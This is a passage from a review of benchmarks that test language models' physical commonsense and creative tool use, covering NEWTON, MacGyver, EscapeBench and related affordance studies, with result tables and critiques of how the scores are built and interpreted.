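Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from the ratings. They took a version of BERT already trained to choose the most likely continuation of a described scene, and trained it further on 5,000, 10,000 or 40,000 four-option comparison questions. This improved its accuracy on the scenarios, which were not in the training data, and more questions improved it further.

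This is a better result than the one from PROST, where training on PIQA made scores fall. But both NEWTON tracks draw on the same 2,800 ratings. Each four-option question uses four of them, so across 40,000 questions each rating comes up about 57 times on average. BERT could have learned that a barbell is rated hard and a crouton soft, and used those labels in the scenarios. It would still have had to connect "hammer a nail" with hardness, which is an achievement for a small model. Showing that it had learned about physical properties more generally would require scenarios with objects that were missing from its training questions.

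### Newer models

Han and colleagues seem to have published the only later results on NEWTON's questions. They turned the scenarios into 1,000 pairs of two-object questions, as they did with PROST. In one pair, the model must choose whether a clothes hamper or an ice cream should go at the top of a backpack, and then which should go at the bottom. NEWTON has no attribute for size, so its ratings can't be used to exclude the hamper as too big. At least three of the six models tested, including Qwen2.5-72B, got both answers right on 60% or more of the pairs. These are open models from 2024 and early 2025, so today's best models would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published their scores on the original tracks.

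Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models would also do better at rating. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models and people understand abstract concepts, had 21 models rate words on 14 dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87 for people. A high correlation is easier to get than a high score on NEWTON, because a model that avoids the ends of the scale can still do well if it puts the words in the right order. When the models had to come up with a concept's properties themselves, however, the best correlation was about 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. The words and dimensions differ from NEWTON's, so the results may not apply to its objects, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that a model which rates a property accurately will also think of it unprompted.

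## MacGyver: improvising with the objects at hand

MacGyver, a dataset from 2023, can show whether a model would think of an unusual use for an object unprompted. PIQA, PROST and NEWTON can't, because they list the possible answers. Each MacGyver problem gives a goal and some objects, and a person or model writes out a solution or explains why there isn't one. Human raters then judge the answer. In a 2023 comparison, people did better overall than all seven models. GPT-4 produced slightly more working solutions than the average person, but fell behind overall because it also offered solutions to problems that had none.

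### Building a problem in three steps

Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write the problems by starting with a plain version, adding a constraint that ruled out the obvious solution, and then adding distractors.

In one problem, the solver has to get cookies out of a tall jar that is too narrow for a hand. The first version provides chopsticks, sticky tape, rubber bands and kitchen tongs. The chopsticks are slightly shorter than the jar, but the tongs can reach the cookies. In the second step, GPT-4 made the tongs slightly too short as well. In the third, it added a piece of string, a plastic straw, some napkins and a magnet. No single object can now reach in and grab a cookie, but the solver could lengthen the tongs by taping the chopsticks to their arms. The magnet is a good distractor because people do use magnets to get metal objects out of narrow places, but it can't pick up a cookie.

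To check that the steps made problems harder, the team had GPT-4 solve all three versions of 200 problems. Adding the constraint raised the share of infeasible solutions from 24.0% to 31.7%, and adding the distractors raised it to 35.7%. The share of solutions that were both feasible and efficient fell from 39.1% to 34.7% with the constraint, then to 25.4% with the distractors. The distractors therefore seem to have made GPT-4's solutions inefficient more often than they made them infeasible.

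The prompts drew on more than 50 places and activities, such as a hotel room, dog training and exploring a cave, and the team filtered out problems that were too similar. The dataset includes about 3,800 different tools, counting a plastic knife and a metal knife separately.

### What counts as solvable

For each problem, three people judged whether someone could reach the goal safely and reasonably with only the listed objects, and whether an efficient solution would need an unconventional use of any of them. Tian and colleagues told the annotators to count sweeping with a broom as conventional and reaching a high place with the broomstick as unconventional. Reheating takeaway food with only a car engine for heat counts as unsolvable, because cooking on an engine isn't safe. The team discarded another 7% of problems as ambiguous or contradictory.

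| Type of problem | Number | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, needs an unconventional use | 1,073 | 64% |
| Solvable with conventional uses | 233 | 14% |
| Unsolvable | 377 | 22% |
| Total | 1,683 | |

More than a third of the problems therefore don't require finding a creative tool use that works, and the headline scores cover all three types. The unsolvable problems still test something useful, because improvising also requires recognising when none of the available objects will work.

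GPT-4 proposed an answer to each problem, and if all three checkers found it valid, it became the gold answer. Otherwise a person wrote a new one. In the tests, raters judged whether an answer would work, so it didn't have to match the gold answer.

Nobody carried out the solutions, so "feasible" means that a solution seemed feasible to people who read it. Those judgments can be wrong. The raters' instructions include Duncker's candle problem, and one of the sample solutions sticks the candle to the wall with melted wax and puts the box underneath to catch the drips. The instructions label this feasible but inefficient, although in Duncker's experiment the wax didn't hold the candle.

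### GPT-4 on the full dataset

GPT-4 gave an efficient solution, meaning one that probably couldn't be shortened, to 18.9% of the 1,306 solvable problems. For another 42.5%, its solution was feasible but inefficient, and for 37.5% it was infeasible. It wrongly called the remaining 1.1% unsolvable.

GPT-4 did worse on the 377 unsolvable problems, proposing a solution to 58.2% of them. In one, the solver has to change a flat tyre, but the lug wrench is broken. The available objects are a stretchy belt, a blunt penknife, duct tape, a hardcover book and a rusty metal pipe that breaks under force. GPT-4 suggested strengthening the pipe with duct tape and using it as a lever, but the expected answer is that none of the objects is strong enough. Tian and colleagues suspect that training GPT-4 to be helpful made it less likely to say that something can't be done.

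### Comparing people and models

To compare models with people, Tian and colleagues used 323 problems and recruited 252 people in the UK who were new to the task. Each person answered up to five problems, so there were at most just under four answers per problem on average. Seven models from 2023 answered every problem once, and GPT-4 also gave about four answers to each, using differently worded prompts. Both people and models could say that a problem was impossible. An answer was correct if it gave a workable solution, efficient or not, or correctly explained why there was none.

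The table totals the answers in four ways. The last two columns show workable solutions as a share of all 323 problems, so they don't count correct explanations of why a problem is unsolvable.

| Score | People, all correct answers | GPT-4, all correct answers | People, solutions only | GPT-4, solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer per problem | 65.1% | 62.4% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
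| Average of all answers | 67.8% | 63.0% | 54.9% | 58.0% |
| Majority correct | 79.3% | 73.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Best answer per problem | 98.8% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 83.6% |

The random and average scores both estimate how well one person does alone, but the average uses more answers. The majority and best scores measure how well a group does. If three out of four people solve a problem, it counts as 75% solved in the average score and fully solved in the majority score. If only one of the four solves it, it counts as 25% solved in the average score, unsolved in the majority score, and fully solved in the best score.

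People lead in every row when all correct answers count, but GPT-4 leads on single and average answers when only solutions count. On average, people correctly explained that a problem was unsolvable in 12.9% of answers, against 5.0% for GPT-4. This 7.9-point lead is larger than GPT-4's three-point lead on solutions.

The best score favours people even when only solutions count, because four people know different things and their answers vary more. GPT-4 often repeats the same mistake across its four answers. People's answers were all correct for 61 problems, compared with 80 for GPT-4, but at least a fifth of people's answers were correct for 319 problems, compared with 293 for GPT-4. The best score is also an upper limit, since a group would have to recognise which of its answers was right to achieve it.

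Tian and colleagues suggest that people produced fewer working solutions because of functional fixedness. A lack of specialist knowledge may also explain it. People did better on household problems, while GPT-4 did better on gardening, farming and fishing. When asked to heat a pizza in a hotel room without letting the iron touch it, people wrapped it in foil and ironed the foil, which was more efficient than GPT-4's idea of using steam from the kettle. On a problem about protecting flowers from aphids, GPT-4 suggested a garlic spray, while the example human answer came from someone who didn't know how to repel aphids. That person may have been able to see garlic as more than food but not known that it repels insects. Some participants may also have given up early because the task felt like unpaid work, whereas GPT-4 would always attempt it.

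The best scores also cast doubt on some of the "unsolvable" labels. Raters accepted at least one person's solution for 88.0% of the 323 problems, so at most 12.0% could have been unsolvable. In the full dataset, 22% are labeled unsolvable. Tian and colleagues describe the sample as representative, but a random sample would very rarely differ that much. It seems more likely that some people found working, or at least convincing, solutions to problems the original checkers thought impossible. If so, a few of GPT-4's supposed failures on unsolvable problems may have been good ideas.

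Claude 2 came second to GPT-4 with 52.7%, and the other models scored between 35.5% and 42.0%. Claude 2 ranked second because of the unsolvable problems, which it identified more often than people did. It gave workable solutions to only 36.2% of the problems, fewer than PaLM 2 (40.6%), a Google model that didn't correctly explain any of the unsolvable ones. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how readily a model calls a problem unsolvable. Size made little difference within the Llama 2 family, where the version with 70 billion parameters scored 41.2% and the one with 13 billion scored 42.0%.

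### How GPT-4's solutions failed

Tian and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions. The most common kind, at 42.4%, was using a tool in a way that wouldn't physically work, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. Another 10.8% were spatial mistakes, such as putting a shoebox inside a DVD case. In 17.7%, the steps didn't serve the goal, such as cutting a comforter into pieces to save space when packing. GPT-4 used tools that weren't on the list in 16.9% and ignored a stated constraint in 9.5%.

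Just over half of the mistakes were about what objects can do or where they fit. About a quarter came from losing track of the problem's text, so a newer model might score higher than an older one on MacGyver by following the text more accurately, without having learned anything more about objects.

Tian and colleagues also address the argument that models fail because they can't interact with the world. They point out that the human participants couldn't see or touch the objects either. This makes the comparison fairer, but people could still draw on years of handling staplers and tape, so a lack of interaction could still explain the models' failures.

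### Two ways of prompting

MacGyver then tested two prompting methods on 180 solvable problems. With step-by-step reflection, the model writes a solution, checks whether each step is physically feasible, revises it, and repeats this until it finds nothing to change. With divergent-convergent thinking, the model first lists what each object could do and whether that would be useful, then writes the solution.

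| Model and prompt | Efficient | Feasible but inefficient | Infeasible | Wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 30.1% | 38.7% | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4, reflection | 32.3% | 45.7% | 21.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4, divergent-convergent | 36.6% | 36.0% | 26.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 2, plain | 16.8% | 23.9% | 33.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude 2, reflection | 17.3% | 33.9% | 38.8% | 10.0% |
| Claude 2, divergent-convergent | 25.6% | 26.4% | 29.8% | 18.2% |
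| Llama 2 13B, plain | 5.3% | 27.7% | 61.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, reflection | 3.2% | 11.8% | 84.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, divergent-convergent | 10.1% | 29.3% | 58.6% | 2.0% |

For GPT-4, reflection reduced infeasible solutions by 9.7 points and raised efficient ones by 2.2 points. Divergent-convergent thinking reduced infeasible solutions by 4.3 points and raised efficient ones by 6.5 points. This difference is to be expected, since reflection checks each step and catches bad ones, while divergent-convergent thinking surveys the objects first, which makes it easier to start with an efficient plan. With only 180 problems, though, the smaller differences could easily be chance. With the plain prompt, GPT-4's share of efficient solutions was also 11 points higher on these problems than on the full dataset, a bigger difference than either method made.

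With reflection, Llama 2 always labeled its first answer mistaken and changed it, and its share of feasible solutions fell from 33.0% to 15.0%. Tian and colleagues conclude that reflection didn't help Claude 2 either, because its infeasible solutions increased. But Claude 2 also gave up on far fewer problems, so its share of feasible solutions rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, almost as much as with divergent-convergent thinking (52.0%). Since all 180 problems were solvable, trying more of them could only raise that share. On the full dataset, Claude 2 might have answered fewer of the unsolvable problems correctly with reflection.

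### Structured reasoning on 100 problems

In 2026, a preliminary study for *CreativityBench* returned to this question with chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The study tested GPT-4.1-mini on 100 MacGyver problems, using either a plain prompt or a detailed list of reasoning steps. With the list, the model had to go through the tools, break them into parts, infer each part's physical properties and possible uses, justify every step and check the constraints. One problem was to get debris off the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a pool noodle broken in half, leaky goggles and long tongs.

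An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, gave each solution scores from 1 to 5. The structured prompt raised the feasibility score only from 3.44 to 3.52. Physical grounding (accurate use of the objects' properties) improved by 0.10 points and tool usage by 0.09. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the structured prompt's solution for grounding in 47% of cases and the plain prompt's in 41%. The plain prompt did better on creativity.

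The paper takes these small gains as a sign that models lack knowledge of affordances that they can flexibly recombine, rather than a way to structure their reasoning. But the experiment varied only the prompt, so it does not establish that the knowledge is missing. GPT-4.1-mini may know enough about skimmers and tongs but fail to search through the combinations, or it may already reason in much the same way without being given the steps. The study does show that this list of steps barely helped this small model.

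Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, repeated the comparison with pictures. They used the same model and judge on 100 MacGyver problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate a picture of each scene. The text gave only the constraints that the picture couldn't show, so the model had to find the objects in the image. Structured prompting improved tool usage, coverage of the constraints and creativity, but correctness rose only slightly, and feasibility and grounding remained limited or inconsistent. In the comparison without pictures, structured prompting had lowered creativity. With differences this small and only one judge, it's hard to tell whether the pictures caused the reversal.

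### Newer models

MacGyver is still in use. Beaty and colleagues use it as the problem-solving task in AGC-Bench, where one problem is to open a jammed desk drawer with objects such as pajamas, a paint roller and an ice cube tray. Three other studies from 2026 score newer models, but they rely on LLM judges, so their scores aren't comparable with the human ratings from 2023. Tian and colleagues have also published the problems, solutions and solvability labels online, so newer models may have been trained on them.

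*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, with 14 models and 300 problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.82 for feasibility, compared with 0.51 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 improved from 0.25 with 8 billion parameters to 0.66 with 405 billion. Qwen3-32B scored 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.65 in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length first. This effect was larger than the list of steps had on GPT-4.1-mini, perhaps because Qwen3's developers trained it to reason this way. Every model scored much lower for effectiveness, and the highest score was GPT-4o's 0.21. The judge agreed with the majority of five human raters on 84.7% of 50 solutions, about as often as the individual raters did.

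Tan and colleagues also measured the range of ideas each model considered. At every step of a solution, they sampled ten possible next steps, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how evenly the model's probability was spread over the groups. GPT-4o scored 2.08 and Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 2.19. They conclude that newer models have become better at solving problems but don't explore more widely. However, ten samples can't score above about 2.3 with the usual natural logarithm, so Vicuna was already close to the maximum and newer models had little room to score higher.

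Larger models don't always propose more feasible solutions. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Efficiency rose with size, from 3.35 to 4.11 to 4.36 out of 5, but feasibility stayed about the same, at 2.86, 2.72 and 2.93. These models are all small, so the result doesn't contradict the improvement in Llama 3.1 over a much wider range of sizes. Training the Qwen3 models on the word-association game Codenames raised all six scores, but by no more than 0.14 points.

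*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) revisited self-correction using 300 solvable problems. Qwen3-8B scored 64.2 out of 100 when it answered directly, 68.2 when it revised its own answer, and 76.3 with debate. In the debate, five copies of the model read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds, and then a judge picked one. Picking from five answers without debate scored only 66.9, so most of the gain came from the revisions. Gemma 3 12B gained less, rising from 76.9 to 78.9 with self-revision and 81.1 with debate. Small models can now benefit from checking their work, which Llama 2 did not in 2023.

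But repeated answers were very similar. Nguyen and colleagues ran each method 15 times per problem and scored the answers' diversity from 1 (all mean the same thing) to 15 (nothing in common). Qwen3-8B scored 1.52 when answering directly and 1.48 with debate. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since every answer is about the same goal and objects. Even so, asking one of these models again is probably a poor substitute for asking another person.

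## EscapeBench: creative tool use over a long game

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive test, unlike MacGyver, which requires one written answer. The model plays a text version of an escape-room game, where it has to find the objects, work out what needs doing, and try out its ideas. The shortest solutions average about 108 actions. Models from 2024 needed two to seven times as many hints as people did, but many of their failures look more like forgetting or giving up than a lack of creative ideas.

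### How the game works

A game consists of scenes, items and tools. Scenes are places, such as a hallway or the underside of a van, and they connect to one another like rooms on a map. Items, such as a locked cabinet, stay in their scene, while tools go into the player's bag. The player has five actions:

- move to a neighbouring scene;
- click an item to examine or operate it;
- apply a tool from the bag to an item;
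- input letters or digits, for example into a combination lock;
- craft a new tool from two tools in the bag.

Before each action, the model receives a description of the current scene, the items it can act on, the neighbouring scenes and the contents of its bag. It also receives its last ten actions and their results. Qian and colleagues combine this input with chain-of-thought prompting and call the basic setup BaseAgent. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly and reacts to the results.

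Every item has a script that lists the actions that change it. In one example, a digital lock first requires a card. After the player applies the card, the lock switches to a second state, in which entering the code 1672 opens a cabinet door. The game engine only checks whether an action matches the script, without simulating physics or evaluating whether the action makes sense.

Eight students with escape-room experience wrote the scripts, working from existing online games and their official guides. The team also tried having GPT-4o write scenarios, but it often left out objects the player could interact with. Its games had only about 12 key steps (actions a player can't skip), while the human-written ones average more than 33.

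### The soap and the zipper

In one puzzle, a handbag has an old, rusty zipper that won't open smoothly. People normally use soap for cleaning, but it is slippery, so rubbing soap on the zipper frees it. The player collects the soap, goes to the scene with the handbag and applies the soap to it. The handbag opens because this action matches the game's script.

GPT-4o suggested using the soap to make a surface slippery, clean something to reveal a clue, or blow bubbles to test for air currents. Llama-3.1-70B suggested sliding a heavy object over a soapy surface, or writing a message that would appear when wet. Qian and colleagues use this case to illustrate that models struggle with creativity. But both models suggested making something slippery, which is the affordance the puzzle depends on. Neither connected it to a zipper, but the published example seems to have given them only the soap,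 not the handbag.

GPT-4o came even closer on a puzzle with an iron weight, a chain and a big brush. The player is meant to attach the weight to one end of the chain and the brush to the other, then drop the weight down a pipe above a fireplace so that the brush clears a blockage. GPT-4o proposed the same tool, but for moving objects that were out of reach. In the game, it could have crafted the right tool for the wrong reason. Similarly, a model that applied soap to the handbag just to clean it would also open the zipper. Successful actions are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a written explanation.

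Some puzzles have little to do with tools. One requires an eight-digit code from a licence plate reading "May California 2011" and a magazine marked "CA 06". The player writes May as 05 and California (CA) as 06, which gives 05062011. GPT-4o answered 05201106, while Llama-3.1-70B got the right digits. Puzzles like this one count towards the same overall score as the soap and chain puzzles.

### Three versions of each game

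EscapeBench has 36 game settings but only 12 distinct scenarios, each in an easy, a normal and a difficult version. The three versions have the same solutions and differ only in their descriptions and feedback. In one puzzle, the player must connect a set of gears with a leather belt.

| Version | Description of the belt | Feedback after a wrong action on the gears |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A metre long, black and tough; would be good for transmission | Suggests assembling something in the gear set |
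| Normal | A metre long, black and tough | Same suggestion |
| Difficult | Same as normal | Only that the action failed |

The easy description states what an object can be used for, while the normal one gives only the object's attributes, and the model must infer the use. Even the normal description says that a leather belt is tough, so the model doesn't need to know that already. Models generally needed more hints and actions in the harder versions, although the puzzles were identical. So a puzzle's difficulty for a model depends partly on how the game describes it.

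Because the versions share their solutions, the 36 settings provide less evidence than 36 separate games would. For example, a model that fails to use soap as a lubricant can miss the same puzzle three times.

### Counting hints

A model makes progress by completing a key step or collecting a new tool. After 50 consecutive actions without progress, the game gives a hint that specifies exactly where to go and what to do there. The model has to follow the hint, so every game eventually ends in an escape. The main scores are the number of hints and the total number of actions. These scores are more informative than a record of whether the model escaped unaided, because a single unsolved puzzle would hide how well it did on the later ones.

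The table shows eight of the twelve models that Qian and colleagues tested with BaseAgent, averaged over all 36 settings.

| Player | Hints | Actions | Progress before first hint | Key steps that took a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 24.8% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 824 | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.5 | 982 | 19.0% | 33.3% |
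| GPT-4o mini | 15.2 | 1,002 | 16.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.5 | 1,103 | 12.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 1,543 | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 1,950 | 6.5% | 54.4% |
| People | 4.3 | 258 | 59.7% | 12.3% |
| Shortest solution | 0 | 108 | 100% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports that models made only 15% average progress without hints. This matches the twelve models' average progress before their first hint, and it is easy to misread as the share of the game they could complete alone. GPT-4o got about a quarter of the way before its first hint, but it completed about three quarters of the key steps in the whole game without a hint. A model that needed a hint for one unavoidable puzzle near the start and solved all the others alone would score very low on progress before the first hint but very high on steps completed without hints.

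The number of actions largely reflects the number of hints, because every hint comes after 50 unproductive actions. GPT-4o's 10.3 hints account for about 515 of its 724 actions. Qwen2.5-7B took 1,227 more actions than GPT-4o, and its extra hints account for 1,095 of them. A model that takes twice as many actions as another isn't necessarily half as efficient at solving puzzles, since it may just have needed more hints.

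Fifty actions also leave plenty of room for guessing. A player with seven tools and seven items within reach could try every combination in 49 actions without understanding why one of them works. Input actions and crafting were the most likely to require a hint. For input actions, this may be because guessing won't open a combination lock. Qian and colleagues suggest that crafting demands more creativity than applying a tool, which seems plausible because the player has to imagine an object that doesn't exist yet.

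### The human comparison

People got much further than the models before needing help, but Qian and colleagues don't report how many people played. In a survey afterwards, 20% of the players called themselves skilled, 40% thought they might be, and 40% said "not really", which would fit a group of only five. Nearly all the players had experience with escape rooms, averaging 5.6 real-life games each, so the "average human" in the results is more like an average hobbyist. The players would have known some of the conventions, for example that an object lying around usually has a purpose.

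The human scores are also hard to reconcile with the rule for hints. If people had to go 50 actions without progress before each hint, their 4.3 hints would account for about 217 of their 258 actions. That leaves 41 actions to complete roughly 34 key steps, collect 25 tools, and walk between locations. The same calculation leaves more than 200 actions for every model. People probably got their hints sooner. If so, the comparison exaggerates their lead in actions and understates their lead in hints, because with more time they might have solved some of those puzzles without a hint.

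### What EscapeAgent adds

Qian and colleagues also built EscapeAgent, which adds two modules to BaseAgent. Both modules are extra prompts to the same model and involve no further training.

The Reflection module keeps a list of unsolved tasks. After every action other than a move, the model can add a task, note a failed attempt, or delete a finished task. An entry might record that a chest needs a matching key, and that clicking the chest and trying the safe's key on it both failed.

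The Foresight module has the model propose uses for its tools before it acts. When the model finds a new tool, it checks the task list and the other tools in its bag for something to apply the tool to or combine it with. When it adds a new task, it checks which of its tools might help. It then tries its proposals one by one. Suppose the model passed the handbag early in the game and finds the soap much later. BaseAgent may have lost all record of the handbag by then, but EscapeAgent can still have the stuck zipper on its task list when it looks for a use for the soap.

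With both modules, GPT-4o needed 5.0 hints instead of 10.3 and took 453 actions instead of 724. Its progress before the first hint rose from 25% to 47%. Weaker models often gained less. Yi-1.5-34B needed 22.6 hints, down from 24.0, and its progress before the first hint did not improve.

The team tested what each module contributed by removing one at a time (an ablation), using the normal version of each scenario.

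| Setup | GPT-4o: hints | GPT-4o: progress before first hint | Llama-3.1-70B: hints | Llama-3.1-70B: progress before first hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseAgent | 9.8 | 19.9% | 14.7 | 17.3% |
| Reflection only | 6.8 | 37.0% | 11.3 | 28.8% |
| Foresight only | 7.2 | 48.9% | 11.0 | 22.3% |
| Both | 5.0 | 44.6% | 7.2 | 28.3% |

Each module helped on its own, and agents with both needed the fewest hints. Qian and colleagues conclude that Reflection alone often does better than Foresight alone, but the evidence is thin. Reflection reduced the number of hints slightly more than Foresight did for GPT-4o, but slightly less for Llama. Both differences were at most half a hint per game, across only 12 games.

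Neither module gives the model new information about objects. If GPT-4o needs half as many hints when it keeps a list and considers its tools systematically, it must already have known much of what it needed. Organising the work helped much more here than it helped GPT-4.1-mini on MacGyver problems, perhaps because a long game gives a model more opportunities to lose track.

Some of the fall in hints also comes from making more attempts. EscapeAgent was less likely than BaseAgent to succeed on its first try at an item, but more likely to succeed within ten tries. It proposes several actions without putting the most promising one first, which is a sensible way to play because wrong guesses carry little penalty.

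### Forgetting, giving up and lacking ideas

A model can fail the soap puzzle in at least four ways, all of which can lead to the same hint. It might never find the soap, or find it and lose track of the handbag. It might return to the handbag, click the zipper once and leave. Or it might have both in view and not infer that soap would help. Only this last failure is clearly a lack of creativity.

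BaseAgent is likely to forget items outside its bag because its memory is short. The bag's contents appear in every prompt, but an item in another scene can drop out of the prompt ten actions after its last mention. A person playing the same game can remember a rusty zipper for an hour. Reflection mainly compensates for this weakness, and it reduced the number of hints GPT-4o used by about 31% without prompting the model to look for unusual uses.

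Memory may also explain why a model that had gone 15 actions without progress rarely made any before the hint arrived. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a lack of the spontaneous insights that people often have. But by then the record of the model's earliest failed attempts has dropped out of the prompt, so it may well be repeating them. Testing BaseAgent with a record of the whole game would help separate the two explanations.

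The team's own examples of mistakes mostly involve something other than creativity:

- Qwen2.5-7B tried to click a decoration that wasn't one of the available items.
- Llama-3.1-70B clicked a magazine again immediately after clicking it had done nothing.
- GPT-4o tried to use a bunch of keys on a licence plate held on by four screws.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro had a metal card and a safe with a slot for it, but clicked the safe once and walked away.

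Qian and colleagues classify Gemini's mistake as not being bold enough to try something creative, and consider it typical of the larger models. But putting a card into a card slot is a very conventional use of a tool, and Gemini's problem in this example was that it gave up too early.

Domain-specific training could also make a model much worse at the game. In a separate comparison, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for mathematics needed 45.4 hints and made no progress before the first one. The general version needed 22.6 and a version specialised for programming needed 22.4. The mathematical training seems more likely to have made the model worse at following the game's instructions than to have removed its knowledge of soap and belts.

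Models can fail an escape game even when it has no tool puzzles. In *Haunted House*, a text game built to compare people with language models, the player has to get out of a house with nine rooms in a three-by-three grid while avoiding a ghost. The player receives a verbal clue after each move, and only has to work out where things are from these clues and update that picture as more arrive. Of 98 people, 31.6% escaped. Seven language models made 140 attempts in total, and the only success was by Claude 3 Opus. Preliminary results suggested that o3-mini-high, a later model trained to reason at length, might do better, though not as well as people.

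*AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests a similar skill with newer models. It borrows the escape-room format, but its tools are software functions and its tasks are deliberately unfamiliar. In harder tasks, more steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Performance gaps among the sixteen models grew sharply as the tasks became harder. The tasks involve no physical objects, so differences in the ability to keep track of a long procedure can produce large gaps by themselves. EscapeBench's total scores combine that ability with creative tool use.

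### Workable ideas that the game rejects

Unlike MacGyver's human raters, EscapeBench accepts only the solutions in its scripts. In one scene, the player carries a rag soaked with engine oil. Oil would loosen the handbag's rusty zipper at least as well as soap, but if the handbag's script lists only soap, the rag won't open it.

A rejected idea sets the player back by more than one action. In the difficult version, the game reports only that the action failed, so the player can't tell whether the idea was physically wrong or just missing from the script. A reasonable player might conclude that the zipper doesn't need lubricating and stop looking for a lubricant. The player then gets a hint, and the score counts this as a failure even though the player had understood the problem. The scores can therefore underestimate creative tool use, particularly in models that come up with many workable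 alternatives.

People face the same scripts, so this objection affects the comparison between people and models less than it affects the scores. It still matters there because someone who has played several escape rooms has practice in guessing what a puzzle designer had in mind, which is a different skill from judging what would work in a real room. Researchers could test how much this matters by collecting the actions that the game rejected and having people judge which ones would have worked in reality.

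Scripted solutions can be checked with little compute and no LLM judge, and every player gets the same response to the same action. Adding more accepted solutions to each script would keep these advantages and reduce the problem, but the designers would still have to anticipate each solution.

### Solutions on the internet

A model might also have read a walkthrough of these puzzles during training, because the annotators took the game logic from existing online games and their official guides. It could then remember to apply soap to the zipper instead of working it out.

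The low scores from 2024 suggest that contamination wasn't helping those models much. A model that had memorised a walkthrough and recognised the game should have got well past a quarter of it before its first hint. Newer models could have seen the game scripts in training, because Qian and colleagues released them with the benchmark's data and code. If a newer model escapes with hardly any hints, it may have become better at improvising, better at long tasks or more familiar with these 12 scenarios. Changing a scenario so that its puzzles need different tools would help to rule out familiarity.

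### Escape rooms with pictures

EscapeBench describes everything in words, so the player has to notice much less than a person in a real escape room would. The text names every item that the player can act on and includes details such as the screw in each corner of a licence plate.

VisEscape (2025) tests multimodal models in 20 virtual escape rooms. The model is given the goal of escaping, but not the smaller problems it must solve along the way. It has to explore the room from different directions, interact with objects, and form guesses from the clues it finds. Some puzzles require it to connect things it saw in different places.

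Pictures add a test of visual grounding, since a model that relies on what rooms usually contain may miss a clue in the image. They also make failures harder to explain. A model that doesn't use an object may have overlooked it, misread it, forgotten it or failed to think of the right use, whereas EscapeBench's descriptions largely rule out the first two. VisEscape also mainly tests exploration and decision-making based on what the model finds. Escaping one of its rooms is good evidence that a model can search a space and combine clues, but weaker evidence that it can find a new use for an ordinary object.

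## Tests of whether models reason from properties or recall known uses

A model that names a good substitute tool may have inferred the use from the object's properties, or it may have recalled that people use the object that way. Similarly, someone who rubs soap on a stuck zipper may have worked out that soap is slippery enough to free it, or may have heard the tip before. The difference matters most for objects and jobs that nobody has written about, because recall doesn't help there.

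Two studies try to separate inference from recall. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, asked for substitutes so odd that a model is unlikely to have read about them, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, didn't tell the model what the object was. The results look contradictory, because GPT-4o did about as well as people in the first study, but the best of 15 mostly newer models scored 18 points below people in the second.

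### Recall and inference in people

People both recall known uses and reason from properties. Gilhooly, Fioratou and colleagues (2007), in *Divergent thinking*, had 40 students think aloud during the Alternative Uses Task. Some answers came from memory, as when a student remembered a father using a brick to stop a car from rolling away. Others came from considering a property (a pencil is sharp, so it can poke holes in paper) or from mentally taking the object apart (a shoe has laces, which can tie up hair). Students typically started with recall, and most switched to the other strategies when they ran out of memories. Those who took objects apart more often also had more novel ideas.

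Even though people talked continuously, the researchers had to guess whether some answers were recalled. Most of the answers they counted as recall named a use without mentioning a memory, and they presumed that the use came from one. Recall is even harder to identify in a language model, because the explanation it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. Gjerde et al. and Jiang et al. therefore rely mainly on task design.

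### Choosing an unlikely substitute

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue in *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) that language models are good at passing on what people already know but poor at discovering anything new. Gjerde and colleagues adapted a task from that paper. In one of their problems, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve, and the options are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The lid is associated with coffee but doesn't help. The plant pot works because the cup can stand in it.

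Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and adults 95.7%. GPT-4 chose it 75.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 58.9%, while guessing would give 33%. When asked which object goes best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as adults.

This design makes word association lead to a wrong answer, whereas in NEWTON's packaging scenario it leads to the scissors.

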